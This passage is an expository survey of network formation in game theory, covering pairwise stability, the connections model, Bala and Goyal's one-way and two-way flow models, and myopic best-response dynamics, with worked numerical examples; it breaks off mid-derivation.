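# Bounded Rationality and Myopic Best-Response Dynamics in Network Formation

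## Networks, payoffs and the limits on those who form them

Network formation is the branch of game theory that studies how people, firms or computers become connected when each chooses their own connections. For example, researchers pick their co-authors and airlines pick their alliance partners, and each choice also affects others who had no part in it. Game theorists specify the payoff each participant would get from every possible network, then try to work out which networks will form and whether the participants could have done better with another.

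Much of this work assumes that participants are boundedly rational. The idea comes from Herbert Simon. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) summarizes his argument that people decide under cognitive and computational constraints and so cannot be perfectly rational. Models of network formation usually represent this as myopic best response, in which participants repeatedly revise their links, each time choosing those with the highest immediate payoff, as if nobody else would react. The process may settle or cycle, and if it settles, everyone may be worse off than they could be.

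### Players, links and distance

The players are numbered 1 to $n$, and a network is a list of the pairs that have a link. With three players, the network {12, 23} links 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, but not 1 to 3. A path is a chain of links leading from one player to another, and the distance between two players is the number of links on the shortest path between them. In the example, players 1 and 3 are at distance two.

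Network formation depends on who can make a link. A bilateral link needs the consent of both players, though either can cut it. Jackson (2001), in *The Stability and Efficiency of Economic and Social Networks*, gives marriage, friendship, alliances and mutual insurance as examples, and contrasts them with advertising and links to web sites. Those are unilateral links, which one player forms alone, supplying the time or money they take. Bala and Goyal modeled unilateral links, first in *Self-Organization in Communication Networks* (1996) and then in *A Noncooperative Model of Network Formation* (2000). In one of their examples, a scientist spends time reading a colleague's working paper, and the colleague need not agree or even know. Because such links have a direction, a drawing of the network needs arrows.

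The standard example with bilateral links is the connections model of Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*. Player $i$ in network $g$ earns

$$u_i(g) = \sum_{j \neq i} \delta^{t_{ij}} - c\,d_i ,$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the distance from $i$ to $j$, $d_i$ is the number of links $i$ has, $c$ is the cost of a link to each of its two ends, and $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. A friend is worth $\delta$, a friend of a friend $\delta^2$, and so on, while a player whom no path reaches is worth nothing. Only direct links cost anything. On a line of four players, the player at the end earns $\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3 - c$ and that player's neighbour earns $2\delta + \delta^2 - 2c$. The exact powers of $\delta$ are not essential: Jackson (2008), in *Social and Economic Networks*, gets the same pattern of results for any benefit that falls with distance.

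### Best responses, Nash networks and pairwise stability

When players can form links unilaterally, a player's best response is the set of links that gives them the highest payoff while everyone else's links stay as they are. An improving response is any change to the player's own links that raises their payoff, whether or not it is the best one.

A three-player network from Bala and Goyal shows the difference between an improvement and a best response. Player 1 has formed links to 2 and 3, player 3 has formed a link to 1, and player 2 has formed none. A link gives only the player who formed it access to the other player's information, including whatever the other player gets through their own links. Each player's information is worth 1 and each link costs 0.6. Player 2 has only their own information, worth 1. Linking to both of the others would improve this to $3 - 1.2 = 1.8$. But players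 1 and 3 each already have access to everything, so a single link to either yields $3 - 0.6 = 2.4$, and only that is a best response.

In a Nash network, every player's links are a best response to the other players' links, so no player gains by changing only their own. The network is strict if any such change would leave the player who made it worse off.

Nash equilibrium stops being useful when links are bilateral, as Jackson explains with an example of two players who would both gain from a link. Each announces whether they want it, and it forms only if both say yes. If both say no, neither can change anything by switching to yes alone, so mutual refusal is an equilibrium. In larger groups too, the empty network is always a Nash outcome when links need mutual consent, as Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç (2008) point out in *Pairwise-stability and Nash equilibria in network formation*. Yet two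 people who would both benefit from a link could presumably talk to each other and agree to form it.

Jackson and Wolinsky's answer was pairwise stability, which builds the conversation into the definition. Write $g - ij$ for the network without the link between $i$ and $j$, and $g + ij$ for the network with it added. Then $g$ is pairwise stable if

- for every link $ij$ in $g$, $u_i(g) \geq u_i(g - ij)$ and $u_j(g) \geq u_j(g - ij)$;
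- for every missing link $ij$, if $u_i(g + ij) > u_i(g)$ then $u_j(g + ij) < u_j(g)$.

In words, nobody gains by cutting one link, and no unlinked pair would agree to add one. (If one of them gains and the other is indifferent, the link forms.)

Pairwise stability is a weak test because it considers changes to only one link at a time. A player might gain by cutting several links at once but not by cutting any one of them, and two players might want to form a link only if they could also drop old ones. Larger groups might also reorganise together. Jackson therefore treats pairwise stability as necessary for a network to last, but not sufficient. Calvó-Armengol and İlkılıç give a condition on payoffs under which a player who cannot gain by cutting any single link cannot gain by cutting several, and the connections model meets it.

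### Stable and efficient networks in the connections model

An efficient network has the highest possible sum of payoffs. Jackson and Wolinsky's results for three or more players depend on the cost of a link. The complete network has every possible link. In a star, one central player is linked to all the others, and there are no other links.

| Cost of a link | Efficient network | Pairwise stable networks |
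|---|---|---|
| $c < \delta - \delta^2$ | complete | complete only |
| $\delta - \delta^2 < c < \delta$ | star | star, often others as well |
| $\delta < c < \delta + \frac{n-2}{2}\delta^2$ | star | empty; in any others, each linked player has at least two links |
| $c > \delta + \frac{n-2}{2}\delta^2$ | empty | empty only |

The top row holds because two players without a link are at distance two or more, so each is worth at most $\delta^2$ to the other. A direct link raises that value to $\delta$, so every missing link is worth adding when $\delta - \delta^2$ exceeds the cost of a link.

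Above that cost, the star has the highest total payoff. It connects all $n$ players with the fewest possible links, $n - 1$, and puts every unlinked pair at distance two, the minimum without a direct link. Any extra link would cost its two ends $2c$ in total and bring them only $2(\delta - \delta^2)$. The star's total payoff is $(n-1)(2\delta - 2c) + (n-1)(n-2)\delta^2$, and the empty network does better once $c$ exceeds the value that makes this zero.

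The conflict in the third row comes from the player at the centre of the star. Each link to a player on the rim gives the centre a benefit of $\delta$ but no indirect connections, and costs it $c$. When $c$ is greater than $\delta$, the centre wants to cut every link, even though each link benefits everyone on the rim. The teaching notes *Evolution of Networks* (2008) give an example with five players, $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.55$. The centre of a star earns $-0.2$ and would earn $-0.15$ after cutting one link. A circle is stable because each player earns 0.4, and would earn only 0.3875 after cutting a link or 0.1 after adding one. The circle's total payoff is 2.0, lower than the unstable star's 2.6.

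Stable networks at such costs can be more complex than a circle. Jackson and Wolinsky found that a tetrahedron-shaped network of 16 players and 18 links, with one player at each corner and two along each edge, is stable at $\delta = 0.9$ and $c = 1$. Its total payoff is about 140, compared with 167 for a star with the same number of players.

The outcome can be worse with four players. Jackson showed that if $c$ lies between $\delta$ and $\delta + \delta^2/2$, the empty network is the only pairwise stable one, even though all four players would be better off on a line. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.55$ as before, the two end players on the line 1–2–3–4 earn 0.325 each and the two in the middle earn 0.15 each. Player 2 can raise its payoff to 0.2 by dropping player 1. Player 3 is then in the middle of a three-player line, earning $-0.1$, and cuts a link. That leaves one linked pair, each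 earning $-0.05$, so either of them will cut the last link, and all four players end with a payoff of zero.

### Four limits on rationality

Player 2 made no slip in that sequence, saw the whole network and got the arithmetic right, but lacked foresight. A lack of foresight is distinct from three other shortcomings that are also called bounded rationality.

Here, "myopic" refers only to short foresight, which means judging a change by the payoff right after it. Others have used the word more broadly. Haller and Outkin (1998), in *Best Response Dynamics and Neural Networks*, call best-response play "rational behavior impaired by myopia" and distinguish myopia in time, where players ignore that others may change their strategies, from myopia in space, where only the local environment influences them. The spatial kind is better treated as a separate limit, partial sight. In the connections model,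 a player's payoff depends on their distance to everyone else, so a player who can see only nearby links cannot work out what a new link is worth.

The two limits can occur separately. In *Network games with heterogeneous players* (2026), which studies games on a fixed network, players observe each neighbour's strategy either with certainty or with a probability below one, and they play a myopic best response in both cases.

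Another kind of limit is error, where a player sometimes chooses a worse option even though a better one is available. The simplest model gives every decision the same small probability of error. In another, quantal response, players choose at random but favour options with higher payoffs.

The last limit is computation. With unilateral links, a player has $2^{n-1}$ possible sets of links to compare, which is 512 for ten players and more than a billion for 31. It is sometimes possible to find the best set without checking them all. But *Network Creation Games with 2-Neighborhood Maximization* (2025) proves that finding a best response is NP-complete in one game of this family, which means that no known method is fast on every large case.

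A myopic best responder has only the first of these limits. They know every link that others have formed, find their own best set of links however many sets are possible, and never choose wrongly. That is a lot to ask of a real person in a large network, arguably more than asking for some foresight in a small one. An improving response demands less, since the player only has to find one change that improves on their present position. When links change one at a time, this means comparing two payoffs, though the player still has to know enough of the network to calculate them. Researchers have studied these limits unevenly. For example, *A Network Formation Game for Katz Centrality Maximization* (2026), which studies players who seek central positions, leaves both limited information and limited computation to future work.

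### What full foresight would require

Among $n$ players there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and each pair either has a link or does not, so there are $2^{n(n-1)/2}$ possible networks with bilateral links. There are 8 for three players, 64 for four, 1,024 for five and $2^{45}$, or over 35 trillion, for ten. Unilateral links can run in either direction, which doubles the exponent, so Bala and Goyal's model has about four trillion possible networks with only seven players.

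If payoffs depend on a player's position and not on their name, symmetry reduces the 64 four-player networks to 11 shapes. But a player with full foresight must also predict, for each network, who will move next and what that player will do, knowing that the others are making the same predictions about them.

Jackson concluded that myopia is natural in large networks. A firm deciding whether to connect its computers to the internet is unlikely to try to forecast how its decision will affect the internet's growth. But airlines negotiating an alliance may well consider how their rivals will respond, because there are few of them and the stakes are high. Myopia is also easier to analyse, and *The Strength of Local Structures in Decentralized Network Formation* (2025) describes it as a "convenient starting point" while leaving the case of forward-looking players open. Foresight does not guarantee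 a good outcome, since Dutta, Ghosal and Ray found payoffs for which no equilibrium among farsighted players sustains an efficient network.

### Markov chains and absorbing states

Myopic players are convenient to model because what they do next depends only on the current network, not on how it formed. A process with this property is a Markov chain. It has a set of states, here the possible networks, and a fixed probability of moving from each state to any other in the next period. An absorbing state is one that the chain never leaves once it enters.

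*Evolution of Networks* sets up such a chain for bilateral links. Each period, one pair of players is chosen at random. If they are not linked and both want a link, they add one. If they are linked and either wants to end the link, they remove it. Otherwise the network stays the same. The absorbing states of this chain are exactly the pairwise stable networks, but the chain may instead keep moving among a group of networks without ever leaving it.

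Suppose four players start with no links, and a link costs each of its two players between $\delta - \delta^2$ and $\delta - \delta^3$. Two players then gain from linking if they are at distance three or more, but not if they are at distance two, and nobody wants to cut a link. The star and the circle are the only absorbing networks. After the first pair links, four of the five remaining pairs share a player with it, so the second link produces a line of three with probability 4/5. The fourth player then joins one of those three, each with equal chance, and only joining the middle one makes a star. Every other sequence of links produces a line of four, whose end players then link to form the circle. The star, which is the efficient network, therefore forms with probability $\frac{4}{5} \times \frac{1}{3} = \frac{4}{15}$, or about 27 per cent, and otherwise the circle forms.

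## Links one player can form alone

The four myopic players who needed each other's consent reached the efficient star only about 27 per cent of the time. Players who can form links alone may do much better. Bala and Goyal proved that in their basic model, myopic best responses lead to the efficient network from any starting point with probability one if a link costs less than one player's information is worth. At higher costs, the players end up with either a wheel or no links.

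### One-way flow and its many Nash networks

Each player starts with a piece of information worth $V$ to anyone who has it. A link costs $c$ and, as before, information flows only towards the player who formed it. Write 1 → 2 if player 1 pays for a link to player 2. Player 1 then reaches, and gets the information of, everyone to whom a chain of arrows leads. Player $i$'s payoff in network $g$ is

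$$\pi_i(g) = V\,r_i(g) - c\,\ell_i(g),$$

where $r_i$ is the number of players whose information $i$ has, including $i$'s own, and $\ell_i$ is the number of links $i$ pays for. Information keeps its full value however many links it passes through, an assumption that turns out to matter a great deal.

In a wheel, each player pays for one link and gets everyone's information, for a payoff of $nV - c$. When flow is one-way, a star needs $2(n-1)$ links rather than the wheel's $n$, because the centre must link to every other player and each of them must link to the centre. No network can give everyone all the information with fewer than $n$ links, since a player who pays for none learns nothing from the others. The wheel is efficient if $c < (n-1)V$, and above that cost the empty network is efficient.

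Whatever the cost, a Nash network is either empty or connected, which here means that every player reaches every other. A partly connected network cannot last, because if the links inside a group are worth their cost to its members, an outsider would gain by linking to one of them. When $V$ is greater than $c$, the Nash networks are exactly the connected networks in which every link is necessary, so that removing any one of them would cut somebody off from somebody else. Bala and Goyal counted them:

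| Players | Nash networks | Different shapes | Wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 58 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 1,069 | 16 | 24 |
| 6 | over 20,000 | over 30 | 120 |

With three players, the five Nash networks are the two wheels (one in each direction) and the three stars. With six players, fewer than one in 150 Nash networks is a wheel. A theory that predicted only that players would reach some Nash network would leave many possible outcomes.

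Far fewer Nash networks are strict. Suppose players 1 and 2 both form a link to player 3 in a Nash network. Player 1 could link to 2 instead and still get 3's information and everything that came through 3, so player 1 has another best response and the network is not strict. Each player in a nonempty strict network therefore receives exactly one link, which gives $n$ links in total, and a wheel is the only network that connects everyone with $n$ links.

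### How myopic players reach the wheel

In each period, player $i$ revises their links with some probability $p_i$ between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and otherwise keeps the links they have. A player who revises chooses a best response to everyone else's links from the previous period. If there are several, the player picks one at random, and each has a positive chance of being picked.

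Bala and Goyal's first theorem is that if $V > c$, this process reaches a wheel with probability one from every starting network. Once there it stays, because each player's present link is their only best response. To prove this, it is enough to show that from every other network, some sequence of moves with positive probability ends in a wheel. Because there are finitely many networks, we can choose a number of periods $T$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that the process reaches a wheel within $T$ periods with probability at least $\varepsilon$ from any network. The probability that it has not reached one after $kT$ periods is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^k$, which goes to zero as $k$ grows.

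Players in the proof move one at a time. Suppose four players have no links, $V = 1$ and $c = 0.6$, and only one player revises in each period.

1. Player 4 links to 1, 2 and 3. None of them has any links, so player 4 cannot get their information more cheaply.
2. Player 1 links to 4, and reaches 2 and 3 through 4.
3. Player 2 could link to 4 or to 1 and would get everything either way. Player 2 picks 1.
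4. Player 3 could link to any of the other three, and picks 2.
5. Player 4 can now get everything through 3, and drops the links to 1 and 2.

The result is the wheel 4 → 3 → 2 → 1 → 4, in which each player earns 3.4.

If the players already have links, Bala and Goyal choose any player, say Ann, and consider the network without her links. Some of the remaining players are at the top, meaning that none of the others reaches them. Ann's best response is to form one link to each player at the top, because together they reach everyone else. The other players then move in order from the bottom up. The first to move reaches nobody except perhaps Ann, and can reach everyone by linking to her. Each later player links to whoever moved just before, forming a chain that ends at Ann. Players who have not yet moved keep their old links, so Ann still reaches everyone throughout. Once the last player has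 joined the chain, Ann needs only a link to that player and drops her other links.

The proof is longer when some players reach each other in a loop, because none of them is above the others. When a loop is at the top, Ann needs a link to only one of its members. Bala and Goyal have the members join the chain one by one, starting with the member farthest from the one through whom outsiders get the loop's information. That way, nobody still waiting depends on a link that has just disappeared.

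This description also makes a best response easier to find. A player only has to work out who is at the top and link once to each player or loop there, rather than compare all $2^{n-1}$ sets of links. The player still has to see the whole network, which is far more than they would need to repeat links that had worked well before.

General results on learning in games had already suggested that a process like this would end in a minimal curb set, a smallest set of choices that contains every best response to itself. But such a set could contain many networks, and the players could move among them forever. Bala and Goyal proved that in their model the players eventually settle on a single network.

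### How long it takes

An event with positive probability can still be very unlikely. If each of four players revises with probability 0.4, the chance that a particular player is the only one to revise is $0.4 \times 0.6^3$, or about 9 per cent. The exact sequence of five moves above requires this to happen five times in a row and two ties to be resolved in the required way, so its probability is less than one in a million. A process that depended on that one route would be of little practical interest.

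Many other routes exist, including ones in which several players move at once. Bala and Goyal's simulations show that the process is fast. They gave all players the same revision probability $p$, drew the starting network at random from all possible networks, and let players choose with equal probability among their best responses. They ran the process 2,000 times for each setting, with three to seven players. With seven players, only 720 of the roughly four trillion possible networks are wheels. Yet when $p$ was 0.4, the players reached a wheel in fewer than 40 periods on average, with each player revising at most about 16 times in that span.

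With four or more players, the process was slower when $p$ was close to zero or one. Hardly anyone moves in a given period if $p$ is low, while if it is high, most players move at once and respond to links that the others are changing. The prediction of a wheel is definite enough to test in the laboratory, and Callander and Plott (2002) did so with groups of six subjects in *Principles of Network Development and Evolution*.

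### What happens without inertia

Bala and Goyal's four-player example shows that simultaneous moves can produce very bad results. Again, $V = 1$ and $c = 0.6$, though the result is the same whenever $V > c$. Every player revises in every period and has exactly one best response.

| Player | Links to | Earns | Best response is to link to | Expects | Then earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 2.8 | 2 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
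| 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 1 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.4 | 1 and 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Player 1 notices that player 2 already has a link to player 3, so 1 drops its own link to 3 as unnecessary. In the same period, player 2 notices that 1 has a link to 3 and switches from 3 to 1. Each relied on a link that the other was giving up, so 1 and 2 are left with only each other's information.

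The new network has the same shape as the old one, with players 1 and 3 swapped and players 2 and 4 swapped. When the players best-respond again, they therefore return to the old network, and the two networks alternate forever. The four players earn a total of 8.0 in every period, compared with 13.6 in a wheel.

Even a little inertia breaks the cycle, because sooner or later somebody stays put while the others move. If each player revises 90 per cent of the time, all four do so in about two periods out of three, and the chance of ten such periods in a row is about 1.5 per cent. Olaizola and Valenciano (2016), in *From bilateral two-way to unilateral one-way flow link-formation*, instead describe a process in which one randomly chosen player revises in each period. The proof covers that version too, since it never requires two players to move together. The theorem requires that players can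 sometimes move alone, and in most real settings people do not all reconsider their contacts at the same moment.

### What happens without random tie-breaking

The other assumption is harder to defend. In the third and fourth moves of the example that began with no links, players 2 and 3 could both have linked to player 4, forming a star with 4 at the centre in which nobody can gain by changing their links. If players kept their present links whenever no change would raise their payoff, every Nash network, including this star, would be permanent. There are 1,069 Nash networks with five players.

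Random tie-breaking lets the players leave the star without making anyone worse off. Player 2 gets the same information from a link to 1 as from a link to 4, and at some point switches to 1. Player 4 now reaches 1 through 2, so it drops its direct link to 1 and saves 0.6. Player 3 then happens to switch from 4 to 2, and player 4 can drop its link to 2 as well, which leaves a wheel. Players 2 and 3 gained nothing by switching and did so only because they were indifferent.

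Bala and Goyal assume that keeping a link costs the same as forming a new one. If a new link cost even slightly more, say because a first meeting takes longer than a later one, players 2 and 3 would no longer be indifferent. They would keep the links they had, and the star would be permanent again. Every Nash network would become strict, because a player in a Nash network can only do as well with a different set of links if that set includes at least one new link. The prediction of a wheel when $V > c$ therefore depends on people changing partners when they gain nothing from it, and on the change costing them nothing.

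### When a link costs more than one player's information

If $c$ is greater than $V$, nobody wants a link to a player who has no links of their own. The empty network is then strict, so a group that starts with no links never forms any. The star is no longer a Nash network, because each of the centre's links brings in only one player's information. The wheel is still a Nash network as long as $c < (n-1)V$, because each player's single link brings in everyone else's information. Bala and Goyal's second theorem is that the process still settles with probability one from any starting network, on either a wheel or the empty network.

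The proof divides the possible networks into two groups. In the first, nobody's best response includes a link. Players drop their links as their turns come, which makes links less attractive to the others, until no links remain. In the second, at least one player, again call her Ann, has a best response that includes a link. Anyone else can form a single link to Ann and get everything she gets, at no greater cost than hers. A chain ending at Ann can therefore form much as before, though she may now leave out some of the players at the top. Any network in the second group therefore has some chance of becoming a wheel, but it may also have some chance of losing every link.

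Three players are enough to show both outcomes. Let $V = 1$ and $c = 1.5$, and start from a star with player 1 at the centre. Player 1 pays for links to 2 and 3 and earns 0, while players 2 and 3 each pay for a link to 1 and earn 1.5.

Suppose player 2 moves first. A link to 3 would be just as good as the link to 1, and player 2 happens to choose 3. Player 1 moves next and drops the link to 3, because the link to 2 now leads there. The network is now the wheel 1 → 2 → 3 → 1, in which everyone earns 1.5.

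Now suppose the players move in the order 1, 3, 2, 3. Player 1 drops both links because it would earn 1 with none. Player 3 can no longer reach 2 through 1, so it switches its link to 2, who still has a link to 1. This leaves the line 3 → 2 → 1. Player 2's link brings in only player 1's information, which is worth less than the link costs, so 2 cuts it. Player 3's link then brings in only player 2's information, so 3 cuts it for the same reason. All three now earn 1, and none will form another link.

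The outcome was open until the last move. If player 1 had moved before player 2 on the line 3 → 2 → 1, player 1 would have linked to 3 and completed a wheel. Even after player 2 cut their link, player 1 could have linked to 3 and restored a line. If one randomly chosen player moves at a time and ties break evenly, a line becomes a wheel with probability 2/3, and the original star does so with probability 4/5.

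In Bala and Goyal's simulations with $c$ between $V$ and $2V$, players almost never lost all their links. This happened once or twice in 2,000 runs with four players, and never with five, six or seven. The process also settled faster than at lower costs, which Bala and Goyal attribute to players having fewer best responses to choose from. But the simulations started from networks drawn at random from all possible networks, which have about half of all possible links, or 21 on average for seven players. They show that a densely linked group is likely to reach a wheel, but a group with no links stays unlinked at these costs, however large it is.

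### When both players benefit from a link

In their published article of 2000, Bala and Goyal added two-way flow. One player still forms the link alone and bears its whole cost, but information travels along it in both directions, as in a telephone call where one person pays and both can learn something. Bala and Goyal found that equilibrium networks again emerge rapidly under a variety of circumstances.

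Galeotti (2005) recounts in *On Social and Economic Networks* that there is again a huge number of Nash networks, but only two kinds are strict. These are the empty network and the centre-sponsored star, in which the centre pays for every link.

Indifference explains this result too. Suppose player 1 pays for a link to player 2, who also has a link with player 3. Player 1 could link to player 3 instead and still reach the same players, so the network is not strict. So in a strict network, if one player pays for a link to another, the second player can have no other links. The only connected network that meets this condition is a star whose centre pays for every link.

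Everyone gets all the information, but the centre bears the full cost of the links. With five players, $V = 1$ and $c = 0.6$, the centre earns 2.6 and each of the others earns 5. The others have no reason to change anything, and the centre cannot do better alone, since each link costs 0.6 and brings in information worth 1.

Galeotti notes that, as in the connections model, the centre drops the links if $c$ rises above $V$, although everyone else benefits from them. With five players and $c = 1.5$, for example, a star would give the group a total payoff of 19 and the empty network would give it 5, yet the empty network is the only strict one. One-way flow does better because the wheel is also strict at the same cost. Each player in a wheel pays for a link that brings in everyone's information, so nobody supports the others at a loss.

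### Information that loses value with distance

In a wheel of 100 players, some information passes through 99 links before it arrives, and some of it would probably get lost or go out of date on the way. Bala and Goyal therefore also studied a version with decay, as in the connections model, where information that travels through $k$ links is worth $\delta^k V$.

With three players and one-way flow, the process still always settles. It reaches a wheel if $c/V$ is between $\delta - \delta^2$ and $\delta$, and a wheel or the empty network if $c/V$ is between $\delta$ and $\delta + \delta^2$. For four players the results are more varied:

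| $c/V$ | When $\delta = 0.9$ | Outcome with four players |
|---|---|---|
| below $\delta - \delta^2$ | below 0.09 | complete network |
| $\delta - \delta^2$ to $\delta - \delta^3$ | 0.09 to 0.17 | may never settle |
| $\delta - \delta^3$ to $\delta$ | 0.17 to 0.90 | star or wheel |
| $\delta$ to $\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3$ | 0.90 to 2.44 | wheel or empty |
| above $\delta + \delta^2 + \delta^3$ | above 2.44 | empty |

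At the costs in the second row, the process can fail to settle because each player in a four-player wheel gets one other player's information third-hand. A direct link to that player would raise the information's value from $\delta^3 V$ to $\delta V$, and this gain exceeds the cost of the link. Players keep moving towards a wheel and then away from it. A star would last at these costs, but the players may never reach one from some starting networks.

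For larger groups, Bala and Goyal relied on simulations of more than 2,000 combinations of $c/V$ and $\delta$ for each number of players. The process settled in every combination with three players, 92.6 per cent with four and 76.2 per cent with nine. When $c/V$ was below $\delta$, the final networks tended to be stars, wheels or mixtures of the two. When it was above $\delta$, they tended to be wheels, several small wheels joined together, or empty. Olaizola and Valenciano note that even the 2000 article does not fully describe the stable networks for one-way flow with decay.

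Bala and Goyal concluded that their two theorems are "fairly robust" to decay. That seems right about whether the process settles, at least in groups of this size, but much less right about which network it settles on. Without decay, four players with $V > c$ always end up in a wheel. With very little decay ($\delta = 0.99$), they may end up in a star at any link cost between about $0.02V$ and $0.99V$. Decay makes the star permanent. Its outer players would otherwise be indifferent between linking to the centre and linking to each other, but with decay they strictly prefer the centre because it is closer to everyone else. At $V = 1$ and $c = 0.6$, the star's total payoff is 12.2, compared with 13.4 for the wheel.

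Decay is also hard on large wheels. As Olaizola and Valenciano observe, a player in a long enough wheel may want a second link to somebody far away. In a wheel of $2m + 1$ players, a link to a player halfway round raises the value of the information a player receives by

$$V(1 - \delta^m)(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^m).$$

The wheel can last only if a link costs at least this much. With $\delta = 0.95$, that is about $0.65V$ for nine players and $16V$ for 101. In the larger wheel, the information a player gets from the others is worth only about $19V$ in total, so that wheel can last only if a link costs between about $16V$ and $19V$. A group with no links would also stay as it is at those costs.

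Two-way flow is just as sensitive to decay. According to *Two-way flow networks with small decay*, Bala and Goyal showed in 2000 that even a very small amount changes which networks are strict. If each additional piece of information is worth as much as the last, a star can then be strict whoever pays for its links, and so can several stars joined together. This is again because outer players are no longer indifferent between linking to the centre and linking to each other. With five players, $V = 1$ and $\delta = 0.99$, an outer player who pays for a link to the centre gets information worth 3.93, compared with 3.91 from linking to another outer player instead. This difference of half a per cent is enough to make the star permanent if the players notice it.

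*Core and periphery in networks* (Hojman and Szeidl, 2008) combines decay with decreasing returns, so that each additional connection is worth less than the one before. The only equilibrium in the model is a star in which the outer players pay for all the links and the centre earns the most. In Bala and Goyal's star without decay, the centre pays for all the links and earns the least.

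## Links that need two consents

In Bala and Goyal's model, a player who wants a link pays for it and doesn't need the other player's consent. When both players must consent, a player's best move may be unavailable because the other player would lose by it. In the connections model with $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.3$, for example, player 1 on the line 1–2–3–4 would gain 0.075 from a link to player 3, but player 3 would lose 0.05 and so refuses.

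### Improving paths

Jackson and Watts (2002), in *The Evolution of Social and Economic Networks*, describe how such a network changes over time. One link changes at a time, and the players who make the change must prefer the new network to the one just before it. From a network $g$, there are two kinds of improving step:

- $i$ and $j$ add the link $ij$ if $u_i(g+ij) \geq u_i(g)$ and $u_j(g+ij) \geq u_j(g)$, and at least one of them strictly gains;
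- $i$ cuts the link $ij$ if $u_i(g-ij) > u_i(g)$, whatever happens to $j$.

A sequence of these steps is an improving path.

Pairwise stability rules out these two changes, so a path must stop at a pairwise stable network and can continue from any other. There are finitely many networks, so a path that never stops must return to one it has already visited, and for some payoffs the players are then stuck in a closed cycle.

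The word "improving" applies only to the players who make each change. When $c$ was 0.55, the four players on a line cut their links one by one until none were left. That was an improving path, although the total payoff went from 0.95 to 0.3, then to $-0.1$ and then to zero.

### Random meetings

An improving path is a sequence of possible changes, but its definition doesn't specify which change comes next. In *A Dynamic Model of Network Formation*, Watts (2001) uses a random process to determine this. The players have the payoffs of the connections model, start with no links and meet in randomly chosen pairs, as in the Markov chain for bilateral links. Rusinowska (2014), in *Strategic Network Formation and Network Allocation Rules*, describes where this process ends for each link cost.

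If $c < \delta - \delta^2$, the process ends at the complete network, because every pair links at its first meeting and neither player later wants to cut the link. The order of meetings affects only how long it takes for every pair to meet, which is about 198 periods on average with ten players.

If $c > \delta$, no link ever forms. The first two players to meet would each get $\delta - c$, which is negative, so they refuse, and every later pair faces the same choice. The empty network is efficient when costs are high enough, but when they are just above $\delta$ it can leave everyone worse off. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.55$, for example, five players stay in the empty network even though each would be better off in the stable circle.

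Between these two costs, the players always end up connected. A link to someone a player cannot otherwise reach is worth at least $\delta$, which is more than it costs, so two players with no path between them link when they meet, and nobody cuts a link if doing so would disconnect them from another player. The efficient network is the star. Watts proved that with more than three players, the process reaches a star with a probability strictly between zero and one, and that this probability falls towards zero as the number of players grows.

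### Two orders of meetings

An example with four players, $\delta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.3$ shows how the order of meetings matters. Suppose player 1 meets each of the others in turn. The tables give each player's payoff after each meeting, with the change in brackets.

| Link added | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2 (+0.2) | 0.2 (+0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
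| 13 | 0.4 (+0.2) | 0.45 (+0.25) | 0.45 (+0.45) | 0 | 1.3 |
| 14 | 0.6 (+0.2) | 0.7 (+0.25) | 0.7 (+0.25) | 0.7 (+0.7) | 2.7 |

The result is a star with player 1 at the center. Player 1 gains 0.2 from each link, the direct benefit of 0.5 less the cost of 0.3, and ends up with the lowest payoff. The others also gain whenever player 1 links to someone new, because the new player is then two links away from them.

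Now suppose that players 3 and 4 happen to meet in the second period.

| Link added | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2 (+0.2) | 0.2 (+0.2) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 34 | 0.2 (0) | 0.2 (0) | 0.2 (+0.2) | 0.2 (+0.2) | 0.8 |
| 23 | 0.575 (+0.375) | 0.65 (+0.45) | 0.65 (+0.45) | 0.575 (+0.375) | 2.45 |
| 14 | 0.65 (+0.075) | 0.65 (0) | 0.65 (0) | 0.65 (+0.075) | 2.6 |

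The result is a circle, which has one more link than the star and a slightly lower total payoff. It is pairwise stable. A player who cut a link would see their payoff drop to 0.575, and two players on opposite sides would each lose 0.05 by linking, since each would pay 0.3 to raise a benefit from 0.25 to 0.5.

To turn the circle into a star centred on player 1, the players would have to add the link 13 and cut 23 and 34. Adding 13 first lowers the payoffs of players 1 and 3 by 0.05 each, and cutting either 23 or 34 first lowers player 3's payoff by 0.075. Player 1 would not want the star even if all three changes happened at once, because its centre earns 0.6 and each player in the circle earns 0.65.

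### Which orders lead to a star

In the first sequence, every new link joined player 1 to a player who had no links. With any number of players, this is the only way a star can form from an empty network when $c$ is between $\delta - \delta^2$ and $\delta$.

To prove it, suppose the star is to have Ann at its centre, and call a network centred on Ann if she is linked to everyone who has any links at all. The finished star is such a network. No improving step leads into this group of networks from outside it. Outside it, at least one player, say Bob, has links but none to Ann. There are two ways in which a single change could fix that:

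1. Somebody cuts Bob's only link, so that he no longer has any. But that link is worth at least $\delta$ to each of its ends and costs only $c$, so neither of them will cut it.
2. Ann links to Bob, who was the only player with links but none to her. Then all of Bob's partners are already linked to Ann, so he is at distance two from her and brings nobody else closer. Ann would gain $\delta - \delta^2$ and pay $c$, which is more, so she refuses.

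Every network on the way to Ann's star must therefore be centred on Ann. Two of her partners will not link to each other, for the same reason that she refuses Bob, so the star can grow only when Ann links to a newcomer, a player with no links. If a newcomer meets one of Ann's partners before meeting Ann, they link because both gain, and the star can no longer form. The same happens if two newcomers meet each other before either meets Ann.

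The exact probability follows by counting pairs, as it did for four players. Suppose $m$ of the $n$ players have joined the star so far, with $m$ at least three. There are $n - m$ pairs that would extend the star, one for each newcomer. But the newcomers would link with any of the $m$ players already in it, which gives $m(n-m)$ pairs, and with each other, which gives another $(n-m)(n-m-1)/2$. The chance that the next new link extends the star is therefore

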